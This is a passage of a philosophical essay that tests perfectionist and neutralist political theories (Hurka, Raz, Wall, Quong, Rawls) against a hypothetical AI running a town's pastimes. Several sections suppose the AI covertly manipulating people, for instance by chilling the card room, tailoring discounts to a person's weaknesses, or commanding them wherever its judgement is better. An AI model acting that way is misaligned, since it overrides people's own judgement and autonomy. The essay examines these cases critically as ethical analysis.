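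Hurka also examines a much more elitist principle, which he attributes to Nietzsche, that a society should maximise the excellence of its few most excellent members. An AI that accepted this would find the two or three best cellists among the 100 and give them everything. *Nietzsche as perfectionist* (2018) disputes the attribution, arguing that the texts do not support it and that Nietzsche did not set everyone a single goal of this kind.

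A milder perfectionist might count everybody but give extra weight to greater perfections, as the squaring does. Wall points out that this can still justify large inequalities, and quotes Thomas Nagel, who doubted that any egalitarianism could be right if it let haute cuisine disappear because not everyone can have it. But perfectionism does not have to be elitist, since one can hold that a rise from 9 to 10 matters as much as a rise from 99 to 100. Hurka's later idea that goods matter more the less one has of them is about balance within a single life, but applied between lives, it would favour the 900, as the square roots do.

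A capable AI would also make the choice between the programmes arise less often. As Spinoza held, one person's understanding need not reduce anyone else's, and an AI that can teach 100 people can probably teach 1,000. The choice would still arise for goods that only a few people can have, such as first place in a competition.

### Liberty, and what nobody can hand over

A principle that requires the greatest development of everyone seems to permit forcing the 900 to take up the cello. Hurka acknowledges the worry that perfectionism is hostile to liberty, and replies that whether it is depends on which states are good. If they include autonomy or self-direction, a perfectionist has a reason to protect freedom.

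Hurka thinks free choice is part of the good because it develops practical rationality. Someone who can only play cards brings about one thing when she plays. Someone who chooses cards from ten pastimes also brings it about that she doesn't do the other nine, so more of what happens in her life is her own doing. If the AI closed the card room to get people studying, it would take away some of this good from everyone, including those who never played.

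Hurka's view of games suggests another reason to prefer willing students. He holds that if something is good, loving it for what makes it good is a further good. A man who takes up the cello because he enjoys the challenge has both the difficult activity and the love of it. If the AI had pressed him into lessons instead, he might have learned to play just as well, but he would lack that love.

These arguments make liberty valuable, but other goods can still outweigh it. Suppose closing the card room takes two units of autonomy from each of the 900 but leads each of them to gain three units of knowledge. The town is then 900 units better off, and a maximising perfectionist has to approve the closure unless some other principle forbids it. She could add such a principle, since perfectionism can be one part of a larger morality, but then that principle would protect the card players rather than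 the value of their perfection doing so.

There is also a practical limit on what anyone can do for other people. Wall observes that many perfectionist goods require self-direction, so we can't compel someone to develop all her capacities or to have a valuable friendship. Kant concluded from such limits that nobody can have a duty to promote another person's perfection. For Hurka, knowing something requires a justified true belief, and achieving a goal requires a justified belief that one would succeed. The AI can tell Nora the name of every rock in the hills, but she won't understand why they are there unless she follows the explanation. It also can't give her the achievement of building a boat by supplying a finished one.

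A perfectionist AI would not have to leave people alone, because it could arrange their circumstances so that they were more likely to develop themselves, as Wall says of people in general. Some of these arrangements are innocent, such as keeping a good teacher in the town, but others are less so, such as making the card room slightly cold or choosing which of Nora's friends to interest in geology first. Nora would then direct her own studies, and the knowledge would be hers. Governments are too clumsy to do this well, so the need for self-direction restrains them more than it would restrain an AI that could predict what each person would choose.

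The theory therefore passes the stagnation test easily, because the AI's goal does not depend on anyone asking for development. It does much worse on the paternalism test. It ranks ways of life by how far they develop people, and a maximiser must act on that ranking whenever the gain exceeds the loss of autonomy, even if the people affected disagree. Raz tries to avoid this with a liberal perfectionism that puts more weight on the plurality of good lives.

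### Achievements a machine could match

Even an AI that never pressured anyone could damage the good that Hurka calls achievement. A woman who spends two years building a boat might wonder whether she has accomplished anything if the AI could produce a better one in an afternoon.

Bradford (2016), in *Achievement*, a post introducing her book of that name, asks why achievements such as writing a novel, running a marathon or making the perfect soufflé are worth the effort. In her academic work, she argues that the value of the product cannot fully explain this, and that achievements are valuable because they are difficult. She considers the will a characteristic human capacity, which people exercise through intense effort. If so, a machine that can do the same task does not make the achievement less valuable, just as cars have not reduced the effort it takes to run a marathon.

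Hurka reaches a similar conclusion by considering games. He adopts Bernard Suits's definition of playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A golfer could carry the ball to the hole by hand, but she accepts a rule against it because she wants to play golf. Getting a ball into a hole is a trivial goal, so any value must lie in the process. Suits imagined a utopia where people could get houses by telepathic command, and one inhabitant takes up carpentry because it requires more skill. The boat builder would be in the same position as this carpenter, and her two years of work would keep the value that comes from its complexity.

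But Hurka holds that an achievement is better in itself if it also produces an independent good, which is why we should admire Nelson Mandela more than Garry Kasparov. If people could grow food and cure diseases by pushing a button, they could still go through the motions of farming and medicine, but they would lack the further value of actually feeding or curing anyone. Today's doctors have that value, and a capable AI could take it from them. Hurka accepts this loss. He compares it with G. E. Moore's point that the best possible world could not contain compassion for real pain, and he thinks a utopia could still be better on balance. An AI that left people ill so that doctors had something to do would cause far more harm than the protected achievement is worth.

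The case is less clear where the stakes are lower. In Hurka's example, a farmer harvests by hand because he can't afford the mechanical harvester he would prefer. His work has some value in itself because it is difficult, even though he regrets the obstacle and so isn't playing a game. A perfectionist AI would therefore have at least one reason not to give him the harvester. It would usually have better reasons to give it to him, such as what he could do with the time. But if he would spend that time watching television, an AI that counted only perfection might decide that he was better off without the machine. Most people would find that insulting, and the farmer would have grounds to object.

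In the undergraduate thesis *Challenging Utopia*, Sharpe (2023) argues that an AI could harm people even while achieving their goals for them, because they also value the work. If every home had a device that made perfect meals, cooking would survive only as a hobby. Sharpe defines the value of a process as whatever the person doing it gets from it, so a bored carpenter would lose nothing if a machine took over. Hurka would say that the carpenter's work still had value, so an AI following his view might have to protect work the carpenter wanted to be rid of.

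Whether a machine's ability reduces the value of a person's achievement also depends on what makes something difficult. Dunkle, in *The Competition Account of Achievement-Value*, proposes that difficulty depends on how hard others would have to work to compete, not on how hard the person worked. This explains why a virtuoso's performance can be a great achievement even if it takes her little effort. But if the others include machines, hardly anything a person does may still count as difficult. A defender of the account could restrict the comparison to humans. People seem to do this in chess, where they still admire champions whom a computer would easily beat.

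Von Kriegstein raises a problem for anyone who derives the value of achievement from human nature. Suppose two women build boats with equal skill, but a freak storm destroys one boat just before it is finished. On Hurka's model, the woman who finishes has 17 units of value and the other has 10, because she never reaches the top goal, which is worth seven. But both women developed and exercised their capacities to the same extent, so if the good is the development of human nature, it is hard to explain the seven-unit difference. Knowledge raises the same difficulty, because someone with misleading evidence can reason perfectly and still form a false belief.

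A perfectionist can say that luck makes no difference and that the two women did equally well. Von Kriegstein thinks that perfectionists should give this reply but that it is highly counterintuitive, since most people think success is much better than failure. If only the exercise of capacities matters, an AI could also put people in a convincing simulation and set them problems there, and their lives would be as good as if the boats were real. Hurka's 1993 theory and his later model both aim to exclude this conclusion by valuing a person's connection to reality, but he then needs a reason to value that connection beyond the capacities the person exercises.

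### Can human nature explain the good?

Philip Kitcher and Dale Dorsey object to an earlier step in the derivation, because human nature seems to include properties whose development has little or no value. Digestion is a plausible example, since having some way of taking in nourishment is essential to a living human, but nobody thinks a person's life goes better because they digest unusually well. Hurka himself wonders why we value the physical side of weightlifting but not of a pie-eating contest, and leaves the question open.

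A perfectionist could accept the odd result that good digestion has a little value. She could also adjust the account of human nature to exclude digestion, as Hurka excludes occupying space by requiring that the property belong to humans as living things. Dorsey replies that these adjustments depend on a prior judgement about what is valuable. Suppose scientists and metaphysicians proved that digestion is essential to humans and reasoning is not. We would conclude that the good does not follow from human nature, rather than that we had been wrong about the value of reasoning.

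Pleasure causes the opposite problem, because it seems good even when it doesn't develop any central capacity. Hurka later accepted pleasure as a separate good, while still counting knowledge and achievement as perfectionist goods. This makes his list more plausible but loses some of the appeal of a single explanation, which Bradford regards as perfectionism's main advantage over a bare list.

Von Kriegstein concludes that a perfectionist cannot adjust the theory to fit our judgements and then cite the fit as evidence for it. This is a strong objection to anyone whose only argument for perfectionism is that it yields the right list of goods. It is weaker against Hurka, who directly defends the idea of developing human nature in the first part of his book. He also openly uses judgements about value to fill in the details. For instance, he claims only that knowledge is the most valuable of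 several plausible ways to understand theoretical rationality, not that theoretical rationality leads uniquely to knowledge. Someone who finds his basic idea compelling can reasonably refine it in this way.

But the objection matters more when an AI acts on the theory. If the goods followed from facts about human nature, the designers could tell the card players that the standard wasn't merely the designers' taste. But if the designers had to judge for themselves which parts of human nature count, the card players could fairly ask why the designers' judgements should prevail over their own.

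## Raz's liberal perfectionism: promoting good options without coercion

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz would give the card players more control than Hurka does. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he defends political perfectionism, but he also argues that people in modern societies live well only if they largely choose how to live. He therefore thinks a government should make sure that everyone has good options and let them choose. Raz makes choice central to his political theory, while Hurka treats it as one good among others and can trade two units of it for three of knowledge.

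### What an autonomous life requires

For Raz, an autonomous person is part author of her own life. Burra (2016), in *Another Look at the Revisionist Challenge to Liberty*, explains that Raz means autonomy as an achievement, and thinks the capacity for it is valuable only because exercising it is valuable. This capacity requires suitable mental abilities (such as planning), an adequate range of options, and independence from coercion and manipulation.

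Raz uses two examples to explain what makes options adequate. A man has fallen into a pit that holds enough food and water to keep him alive. He can decide when to eat and sleep, but nothing he decides makes much difference to his life. A woman shares a small island with a fierce animal that hunts her, so she can think only about staying alive. Neither of them is autonomous, because his choices are all trivial and hers are all momentous.

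An adequate range of options must also be varied. People must be able to use all the capacities they have an innate drive to use, such as moving about, imagining things and occupying their minds, and they must be free to leave any of them undeveloped. A person's choices also must not be dominated by the need to protect the life she already has. If a pianist must obey someone or have his fingers broken, his options are inadequate, even if he could live well without the piano.

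Independence is a separate condition because one person can violate another's autonomy without removing any of her options. An AI that made the card room slightly cold would leave every pastime available, but it would be steering the players' choices in a way they did not notice.

A more considerate AI could still leave people with too little control. Steven Wall's *Autonomy and Options* describes someone who gets a life because she would choose it, but has no say in whether she gets it. An AI that predicted people well enough could put the whole town in this position. It could book Nora's card evenings before she had thought about them, and never be wrong. Wall thinks such a life is deficient because the person does not shape it herself. So an AI that took autonomy seriously would have to wait for Nora to choose, even if it already knew what she would choose.

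### Many good lives and some worthless ones

Raz thinks that there are many genuine goods and that nobody can fit all of them into one life. Many pairs of goods are incommensurable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. *Raz on practical reason and political morality* (Floyd, 2016) gives careers in medicine and law as an example. Reason rules out some options but usually leaves several, and people then choose by taste or by the goals they already have. The longer someone pursues a goal, the stronger their reasons to continue, so a man who has fished for 30 years has reasons to go on fishing that a beginner lacks.

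If cards and the cello are incommensurable, the 900 are not making a mistake, and no total like Hurka's 17 units ranks their pastime below the cello. But Raz doesn't think every pastime is good. He holds that autonomy is valuable only when a person uses it to pursue something good. Freely choosing to be cruel to animals does not make the cruelty better, and someone who has no chance to be cruel has lost nothing of value. An AI following Raz would have to decide whether the town's television has modest value or none.

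Most goods also depend on social practices. Chess requires an opponent, and as Burra notes, someone can regularly design buildings without being an architect, because a profession depends partly on social recognition. This limits what an AI can supply. It might build a town a concert hall in a week, but the town will have an orchestra only if enough people want to play in one.

### From autonomy to duties

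Raz derives three duties from the value of autonomy. People must tolerate one another's ways of living, help one another acquire the mental capacities that autonomy requires, and provide everyone with an adequate range of options.

The duty to provide options is demanding. As Floyd describes it, the state should support minority religions, cultures and arts, as long as each would benefit at least one group. This may require spending disproportionately on small groups. Suppose teachers and workshops for the 100 cost a fifth of what the AI can spend on pastimes. It would then spend more than twice as much on each of the 100 as on each of the 900.

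Floyd argues that Raz's own account of reasons undermines this duty. An opera lover can reasonably prefer not to pay for other arts, because they are incommensurable with opera and her attachment gives her extra reason to favour it. Most people don't follow a minority art, so a reasonable majority will probably vote to give it less support than the duty requires. Raz argues that moral reasons can outweigh such attachments, but Floyd does not think this solves the problem. An AI in charge of the budget could perform the duty regardless of any vote. It would then override the 900's views on how to spend the town's resources, but not their choices about how to live.

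Raz also derives a version of John Stuart Mill's harm principle, on which the law may coerce people only to prevent harm. He understands harm broadly and thinks people harm others when they fail to provide the options they owe them, so the state may tax people to pay for those options. But it may not coerce a person merely because her way of life is bad for her.

Raz thinks people lose nothing valuable when the law closes off a worthless option, so he objects to coercion because of the other damage it does. Prison takes away nearly all of a person's choices, including the good ones. A threat also subjects her will to someone else's, and may insult her by treating her as unable to run her own life. In *Freedom and Autonomy*, Raz (1986) proposes a perfectionism that gives up coercion and maintains the conditions in which people can pursue many good ways of life. He makes an exception for some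 paternalistic measures that serve autonomy itself, so he can accept many safety rules.

### When people should obey a better judge

Whether a government may force people to do something is one matter, and whether they ought to obey it is another. Raz's answer to the second is the service conception of authority, on which an authority is legitimate only if it helps people act on reasons they already have. Kirby (2017), in *The Service Conception*, sets out three conditions:

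1. Normal justification: the person would conform better to her reasons by following the authority's directives than by not following them.
2. Independence: on this matter, conforming to those reasons is more important than deciding for herself.
3. Dependence: the authority reaches its directives by trying to weigh the reasons that already apply to her.

Suppose the AI tells Nora not to take two medicines together. It knows more about drugs than she does, getting the answer right matters more than working it out herself, and the AI is considering her health. She then has a duty to comply. The directive gives her a new reason and excludes some of her others, so she shouldn't take them together merely because it would be convenient.

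Human officials fail the first condition in most areas of life. A health minister may know more than Nora about drug safety, but not about whom she should marry or how she should spend an evening. So the minister has no authority over those choices, even if we set independence aside.

Suppose the AI has better judgement than anyone in the town about everything, including Nora. If it sincerely tries to weigh her reasons, it meets the dependence condition, and it meets the normal justification condition wherever those reasons favour one option. Pluralism still protects some of her choices. If bridge and the cello are incommensurable, an order to take up the cello can't help her conform to her reasons, because they don't favour either. But wherever one option is better, only the independence condition in Raz's theory can prevent the AI's judgement from becoming her duty.

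That condition compares the value of getting a decision right with the value of making it oneself. If Nora would decide correctly 50 times in 100 and an ordinary adviser 55 times, she would make five fewer mistakes by obeying the adviser. Obeying an AI that was right 99 times would mean 49 fewer. The value of deciding for herself is the same in both cases, but with the AI it has to outweigh a much larger gain.

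Raz can reply that some decisions are good partly because of who makes them. A marriage that the AI ordered Nora to enter would not be the same relationship as one she chose, however well the AI matched the couple. This reply is persuasive for marriage, friendship and a career, but less so for whether to watch another hour of television. Nora could hand over any one such small decision without much loss, but if she handed over all of them, she would be the author of very little of her life. The exception therefore has to cover enough of her small decisions as well as the momentous ones, and Raz's formula does not specify how many are enough.

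Another problem is who applies the exception. Raz holds that people's reasons are facts, which can hold even if no one believes in them. So there is a fact about when Nora should decide for herself, and an AI with better judgement would presumably know it better than she does. Her independence would then extend as far as the AI correctly judged it should.

Kirby asks whether Raz needs a fourth condition, that people must reliably believe the other three hold. Raz appears to accept it in *The Problem of Authority*, because he says there that an authority must be knowable to its subjects. Under this condition, someone who follows an authority still relies on her own judgement about whom to follow. But Kirby finds that Raz's account of perfectionist government works only without the condition, since such a government has to deal with citizens who have false beliefs about the good. If the condition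 applies, a card player who doubts that the AI knows how he should live has no duty to obey it, and its authority amounts to little more than guidance he has consented to. If the condition is dropped, he could have a duty to obey an AI whose authority he has never accepted. A long record of good medical advice might persuade him to trust the AI about medicine, but it would be weak evidence that the AI knows how he should live.

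Other critics deny that better decisions are enough to justify authority. Rondel (2012), in *Raz on Authority and Democracy*, argues that the soundness of democratic decisions can't fully explain their authority. Seth Lazar's *Automatic Authorities* (2024) raises the related worry that the few private employees who design recommender and search algorithms shape the terms of everyone's social life without suitable authority to do so. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) argues that an aligned system may pursue the right objectives without anyone having the right to impose them. Raz gives consent only a small role. According to Kirby, it can make a regime legitimate if the regime would otherwise fall just short. An AI that comfortably met Raz's conditions would therefore not need the town's consent, which counts against treating those conditions as sufficient for an AI.

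### Taxes and subsidies

Even if the AI never gives orders, it can change what things cost. Raz allows governments to subsidise good activities and tax bad ones. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron objected in 1989 that this is manipulative. If the AI makes cello lessons free and doubles the price of cards, some people will switch to the cello because of the price rather than anything good about playing it. The AI would have interfered with their attempt to choose on the merits.

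One reply is that prices don't reflect merit even without subsidies. Cards, for example, are cheap because cardboard is cheap. A subsidy that keeps the town's only cello teacher in business also gives people an option they would otherwise lack, and autonomy requires options. Raz accepts that the taxes that fund subsidies are coercive, but holds that taxes are justified when they protect or promote autonomy for everyone.

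This is a good defence of supplying options, but a poor defence of a tax meant to drive people away from cards. It also assumes a public price that is the same for everyone. An AI could work out the exact discount that would get Nora to switch to geology, and offer it on the evening she was most likely to accept. That would be much closer to managing her than to stocking the town with good options. Jonathan Quong argues that even ordinary non-coercive promotion is paternalistic. He also accuses Raz of inconsistency, but Kramer defends Raz against that charge in *One Cheer for Autonomy-centered Perfectionism*.

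### Why not forbid worthless options?

Robert George argues in *The Unorthodox Liberalism of Joseph Raz* that Raz's perfectionism provides no principled reason to rule out laws against victimless immorality. If autonomy has no value when someone uses it badly, a law that prohibits only bad choices seems to destroy nothing of value.

Raz's answer about prison depends on how imprecise the law is. Suppose one of the 900 spends his days splitting pebbles on the beach, which is Wall's example of a pointless activity. A government could stop him only by threatening a penalty that would damage the rest of his life. An AI could have a machine clear away the pebbles every night, which would leave him all his other options. Raz's objection about collateral damage therefore applies less the more precisely an AI can interfere.

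Raz can still say that the machine invades the man's independence, whereas a tide that swept away the same pebbles would not. But this is a weak defence, because Raz also holds that coercion by an ideal liberal state committed to protecting autonomy does not insult its citizens. If the AI's designers shared that commitment, its interference would not insult the man either.

Wall's account of interference gives Raz only limited support. Wall thinks unjustified interference makes a person's remaining options worse, by an amount that depends on her relationship with whoever interferes. Interference by a spouse or an employer worsens her options across much of her life. Interference by a large, impersonal government has almost no such effect, in Wall's view, though she can properly resent it. An AI that talked to people every day might be more like an employer than a distant government. If so,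 its interference would do more damage than a law imposing the same restriction.

These difficulties suggest that Raz's harm principle is only as strong as the argument from autonomy that supports it. Tahzib, in *What is the explanatory role of the harm principle*, concludes more generally that philosophers should spend less time on concepts such as "harm" and instead compare whole theories of morality and justice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Limits of Law* (2006) also suggests that principled limits to the law are hard to find.

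Another reply to George is that bad options have some value for autonomy. *Revisiting Raz on Autonomy* (2025) concludes that Raz goes too far in claiming that bad options don't matter and that autonomy is valuable only in pursuit of the good. Other critics extend Hurka's point about choice to bad options. They hold that card players who turn down the chance to split pebbles have shaped their own lives a little more than if they had never had the chance. Wall accepts this up to a point, but adds that people always have opportunities to choose badly and don't need anyone to supply more. On his view, the AI has some reason not to remove the pebbles, but no reason to provide extra ones.

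Wall's more difficult example is the painter Gauguin, in Bernard Williams's partly fictional version of his life. Gauguin abandons his family to paint in Polynesia. Leaving them is immoral, but painting is a worthwhile pursuit and he has already devoted much of his life to it. Wall thinks being able to leave serves Gauguin's autonomy, although Gauguin has no claim on others to provide an option that involves wronging his family. An AI might be right to block his departure for his family's sake, but he would still lose some autonomy.

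### Why more options are not always better

Wall rejects the proposal that people should have the most "robust" set of options, meaning the best combination of number and variety. An AI might adopt a similar goal, trying to provide as many good options as possible, if good options serve autonomy.

One problem is that people have an interest in giving up some of their future options. A couple who marry on equal terms do this, and making that commitment is one way they lead their own lives. An AI that kept finding each of them new partners would give them more options but undermine their plans.

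A second problem comes from what Wall calls enticing options, which people tend to take up once they are available. In his extreme example, the Sirens' songs overwhelm anyone who hears them. People can resist ordinary temptations, but may still be drawn into lives they did not want when they thought about it beforehand. If one of the 100 means to finish her boat, and the AI offers her an endless supply of television made to her taste, she gains an option but may become less likely to live as she intended.

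But people also need to be open to new ways of living, and some of these will tempt them. Geology might draw a devoted card player away from cards, just as television draws the boat builder away from her boat. Wall offers no formula for telling a distraction from a worthwhile new interest. He judges options by how well they engage the person as well as by how good they are, so excellent options that interest nobody do nothing for autonomy. That makes it harder for an AI to justify filling the town with cellos just because they are good options.

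Whether a person has adequate options also depends on her past commitments. Wall calls an option "vital" if someone needs it to go on living the life she has chosen. If a man has organised his life around a family farm and the market drives such farms out of business, he may no longer have an adequate range of options, even if he could take any of a hundred other jobs. Raz agrees that a person's projects become harder to replace the longer and more deeply she is committed to them.

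Supporting autonomy therefore means preserving some existing options. If an AI that can improve the town quickly replaces the farm with something more productive, it may take away the farmer's way of life, but if it preserves every vital option, it may leave no room for new ones. Wall suspects that no set of options would be adequate for every member of a modern society. He thinks the farmer's interest in keeping his farm doesn't necessarily entitle him to have others pay for it, since the cost may be too high to impose on them. But if they refuse, he thinks they should admit what the farmer has lost and not claim that the other jobs make up for it.

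### Raz's position on the two tests

An AI that followed Raz would do better on the stagnation test than one that serves requests, but it wouldn't clearly pass. It would have to help everyone acquire the capacities for autonomy and keep a varied range of good options open, even if few people used them. It would not have to preserve any particular practice, because the duty to support one lapses when nobody is devoted to it. Adults would not have to develop further. Raz's requirement of variety may also be quite easy to meet. Wall points out that the Old Order Amish seem to satisfy it, even though he thinks they lack the range of options that autonomy needs. Raz might expect people's innate drives to keep them active, but they could be active and still play the same card games for 40 years.

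Whether the AI passes the paternalism test depends on how it behaves. It can keep a workshop open and tell people about it without going against or around their judgement, and pluralism means it need not rank the cello above bridge to do so. It would fail if it tuned discounts to each person's weaknesses or secretly removed the pebbles. It would also fail if it could issue commands whenever its better judgement outweighed the value of a person's own decision. To pass, it would have to treat the independence condition as a fixed limit in matters of how to live, although in the service conception that condition is a comparison. Even then, the AI would still be sorting worthwhile options from worthless ones when it decided what to supply. Raz thinks governments may do this because he rejects neutrality between conceptions of the good. A neutralist would object to the sorting however gently the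 AI acted on it.

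## Liberal neutrality: why power should not take sides on the good life

A neutralist can agree with Raz that splitting pebbles is a worthless way to spend one's days. But she holds that no one with power over the pebble splitter may act on that opinion, whether by removing the pebbles or by funding every pastime except his.

### What has to be neutral

A policy can be neutral in its effects, its aims or its justification. It is neutral in effect if it makes no way of life easier or more attractive relative to the others. It is neutral in aim as long as those in power are not trying to favour one. It is neutral in justification if their reasons for it do not depend on any way of life being better than another.

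Suppose the AI builds a bridge to shorten the journey to hospital, and the traffic drives away the fish. The bridge isn't neutral in effect, because fishing declines. But the AI didn't build it to discourage fishing, and the case for it doesn't depend on fishing being inferior. The political philosopher John Rawls did not ask for neutral effects, because he thought any set of institutions would lead some ways of life to spread and others to die out. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* takes a formula for neutral aims from his main work on the subject, *Political Liberalism* (1993). It says that the state should do nothing intended to favour one comprehensive doctrine (a person's wider view of what is right and good in life) over another.

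Neutral reasons can support a policy with a partisan aim. In an example from Wall's article in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a government promotes one religion because doing so will keep the peace. Similarly, an AI might push people to join the orchestra because players need less medical care. Some neutralists therefore require both neutral reasons and neutral aims.

Gerald Gaus sets a stricter standard. Mang (2013), in *Liberal Neutrality and Moderate Perfectionism*, explains that for Gaus a law is justified only if every rational and reflective citizen has conclusive reason to accept it. Smokers and non-smokers may all value health, but they disagree about how much illness the pleasure of smoking is worth, so Gaus thinks anti-smoking policies fail to meet this standard. An AI that followed it could do very little to improve anyone's habits.

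### Respect, disagreement and endorsement

Charles Larmore defends neutrality by appealing to respect for persons, whom he describes as "capable of thinking and acting on the basis of reasons". Those who hold power over a card player respect him only if they can justify their use of it to him as well as to themselves. If he has thought about difficult music and does not see that it is superior, they can't appeal to its superiority and have to argue from premises he shares.

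Raz objects that this confuses respect for a person with respect for his present opinions. A card player can change his mind, and an AI that openly gave him good reasons to take up the cello would be appealing to the capacity Larmore values. Martha Nussbaum replies that people's views about the good are part of their search for meaning, so a government that denigrates those views treats the people who hold them as lesser citizens. But Wall points out that this argument protects only the commitments that are central to someone's identity. It does much less for someone who watches television because it happens to be on than for a man who has fished for 30 years and thinks of himself as a fisherman. Many of the 900 have pastimes rather than doctrines, so an argument that fits religion well may not protect them.

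Rawls instead starts from disagreement. He argues that careful people weigh complex evidence differently, partly because they have lived different lives, so in a free society they will go on disagreeing about how to live. He calls this diversity "a permanent feature of the public culture of democracy" (quoted in Volberg, 2015, *Perfectionist Liberalisms and the Challenge of Pluralism*). A state that took sides would use the power of all its citizens to serve an ideal that many of them could reasonably reject.

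Rawls's argument is about what people can accept, so even a very capable AI could not settle the matter just by finding out who is right. The 900 can't accept a proof they are unable to follow. If the AI explained its conclusion so well that everyone came to agree, many neutralists would let it act, because they object only to promoting disputed ideals. That exception is risky, because an AI persuasive enough to create agreement without good reasons could do so and then cite the agreement to justify acting.

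Rawls also thought that people need to believe their plans are worth carrying out, and that a state which ranks those plans can damage their self-respect. A card player might ignore a government minister's low opinion of cards, but would find it harder to ignore the same opinion from an AI that everyone considers wiser than themselves. Wall answers that people may have an interest in self-respect they have earned by living a life that really is worthwhile.

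Ronald Dworkin (not Gerald Dworkin) holds that nothing improves a person's life unless she endorses its value. Will Kymlicka's version is "No life goes better by being led from the outside". Perfectionists have to answer this claim, known as the endorsement constraint, because they want to improve people's lives and it implies that steering people may fail to do so. The constraint is very plausible for prayer, which seems to do nothing for someone who prays without believing. If the cello is like prayer, steering the card players into lessons would not benefit them.

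Critics say the constraint is generalised from a few favourable examples. They argue that someone with no opinion about art who visits a museum because it is free may still benefit, as long as the visit doesn't feel alien to him. Hurka adds that removing a worthless option need not force people into an activity they don't value, since they can choose among the remaining options. Dworkin replies that living well means responding skilfully to the challenge one's life presents, and that others do not improve this challenge by simplifying it in advance.

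The constraint also allows later endorsement. After five years of study, Nora would rate it at 9 and presumably endorse it. Dworkin does not count endorsement that someone produces by weakening a person's ability to reflect, so he can rule out the treatment that makes her love lying still. But he has weaker grounds for objecting to an AI that teaches her patiently until she agrees.

Quong thinks neutralists should not rely on Dworkin's argument, because it is itself a disputed view of the good life. *In Defence of Comprehensive Liberalism* (Colburn, 2012) reports that Quong denies both that liberalism must rest on an ideal of the good life and that a liberal state may promote ways of life for their intrinsic value. Quong argues that liberals who rely on autonomy face a dilemma. If autonomy rules out all coercion for a person's own good, it will probably rule out subsidies and incentives with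 the same aim. If it allows those, it can't support a general rule against coercing people for their own good.

Colburn replies that an autonomous person must be responsible for how her life goes, and that coercion always reduces her responsibility. He adds that her life is not autonomous if it matches her values only through "benevolent external management". This second point applies even to an AI that favours no way of life, as does Wall's objection to a life that someone else arranges by predicting a person's choices.

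### Two definitions of paternalism

Whether a free cello lesson can be paternalistic depends on the definition. On Gerald Dworkin's definition, A acts paternalistically towards B when three conditions hold:

1. What A does interferes with B's liberty or autonomy.
2. B has not consented.
3. A acts only because A believes this will improve B's welfare or otherwise promote her good.

In *Liberalism without Perfection* (2011), Quong drops the requirement that paternalism involve interference. He defines A as acting paternalistically when A tries to benefit B in some matter because A doubts that B would manage it well herself, even with the relevant information.

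| What the AI does | Gerald Dworkin | Quong |
|---|---|---|
| Closes the card room for the players' own good | Paternalistic | Paternalistic |
| Offers free cello lessons because it thinks people would spend the money badly | Not paternalistic | Paternalistic |
| Warns a player of a danger he doesn't know about | Not paternalistic | Not paternalistic |
| Funds an orchestra because great music is worth having | Not paternalistic | Not paternalistic |

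The free lessons show how the two definitions differ. The AI could have given every adult the cost of the lessons in cash, and anyone who wanted to learn could have paid a teacher. If it gives lessons because it expects people to waste the cash, it is judging their competence negatively. Quong thinks this fails to treat them as equals, because it presumes that they cannot form and pursue their own view of the good. But the AI might instead subsidise the teacher because she will leave unless 20 pupils enrol at once, which no single pupil can arrange. It would then be solving a coordination problem, and Quong's definition would not apply.

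Wall replies that presuming people make mistakes does not insult them. A state presumes this whenever it enforces a view of justice that some citizens dispute. His reply seems right for a general subsidy, which expresses no judgement about anyone in particular. It is less convincing when an AI works out that Nora, but not her neighbour, needs a discount to make a good choice.

The paternalism test does not exactly match either definition. An open offer of cello lessons passes the test, but Quong might still call the offer paternalistic. Defenders of the middle positions therefore need either a reason to reject his definition or a motive for their offers that does not involve doubting people's competence.

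### Contested justice and contested good

Perfectionists often accuse neutralists of applying a double standard. People in the town disagree about fairness as well as about how to live, so a neutral AI that divides up workshop time has to act on some disputed view of fair shares. If disagreement prevents the AI from promoting the cello, it is hard to see why it doesn't also prevent the AI from enforcing justice.

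Quong answers that the two kinds of disagreement have different structures. Suppose one woman thinks workshop time should go to those who need it most, and another thinks it should go to those who maintain the tools. Both accept that everyone in the town is free and equal and that the arrangement should be fair to all. Whichever way the AI decides, it can give the loser a reason she already recognises as a reason, even if she would have weighed it differently. Quong calls this a justificatory disagreement. He thinks disagreements about the good are usually foundational, meaning the parties share no premises from which to argue. A card player who sees no value in difficulty has no such reason to accept a policy that favours the cello.

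This is a good answer for typical cases, but the distinction is less sharp than Quong needs. Two musicians who argue about whether jazz or chamber music is the finer pursuit may share most of their premises. And someone who denies that he owes other people any opportunities seems to disagree about the foundations of justice. Quong can exclude this person because he defines "reasonable" citizens as people who accept the basic ideas of freedom, equality and fairness. But then the difference between justice and the good depends partly on that definition. A perfectionist could instead define reasonable citizens as people who accept that developing one's abilities is worthwhile, and neutralists would need some further reason to reject that definition.

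Other perfectionists accept that the use of power must be justified by shared premises, and argue that some judgements about the good are shared. Mang lists Richard Arneson, Simon Caney and Joseph Chan among those who would let the state rely on plausible, widely accepted judgements. He proposes qualifying such judgements, since "friendship is good" may be false of some hermit. He thinks nobody can reasonably doubt that human relationships contribute to the good life of "most, if not all, people", and he says the same about art. An AI could use such judgements to justify supporting many pastimes at once, but not to justify steering anyone from cards to the cello, since they do not rank one above the other.

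As a compromise, Wall proposes a restricted principle of neutrality. To the extent that the state promotes the good, it should give even-handed support to ideals that cannot be ranked by reason, provided they are open to people in the society and have adherents there. If bridge and the cello can't be ranked by reason, an AI following the principle would treat them equally, though it could still refuse to fund pebble splitting. Like Raz's duty to support minority practices, the principle stops applying to an ideal once it has no adherents.

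Volberg thinks that no perfectionism of this kind can satisfy liberals, however many ways of life it approves. He argues that liberals treat individuals as the final judges of what is good for them, whereas a perfectionist thinks its list of good lives is correct whatever they say. Raz could reply that this definition of "liberal" assumes the neutralist conclusion. Still, the card players would give up the final say over whether cards are good for them, because Wall's principle protects card playing only while the AI judges that reason can't rank it below something else.

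### From states to an AI

The case for an AI being neutral is stronger when the AI is harder to leave. Rawls was writing about states, which most people are born into and cannot easily leave. Nobody asks a chess club to be neutral about chess, because people who dislike the game can go elsewhere. An AI assistant with many competitors is more like the club. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* proposes "neutrality through diversity", in which each system may have a bias as long as people can choose among systems with different biases. That doesn't help people in the town, where one AI supplies nearly everything.

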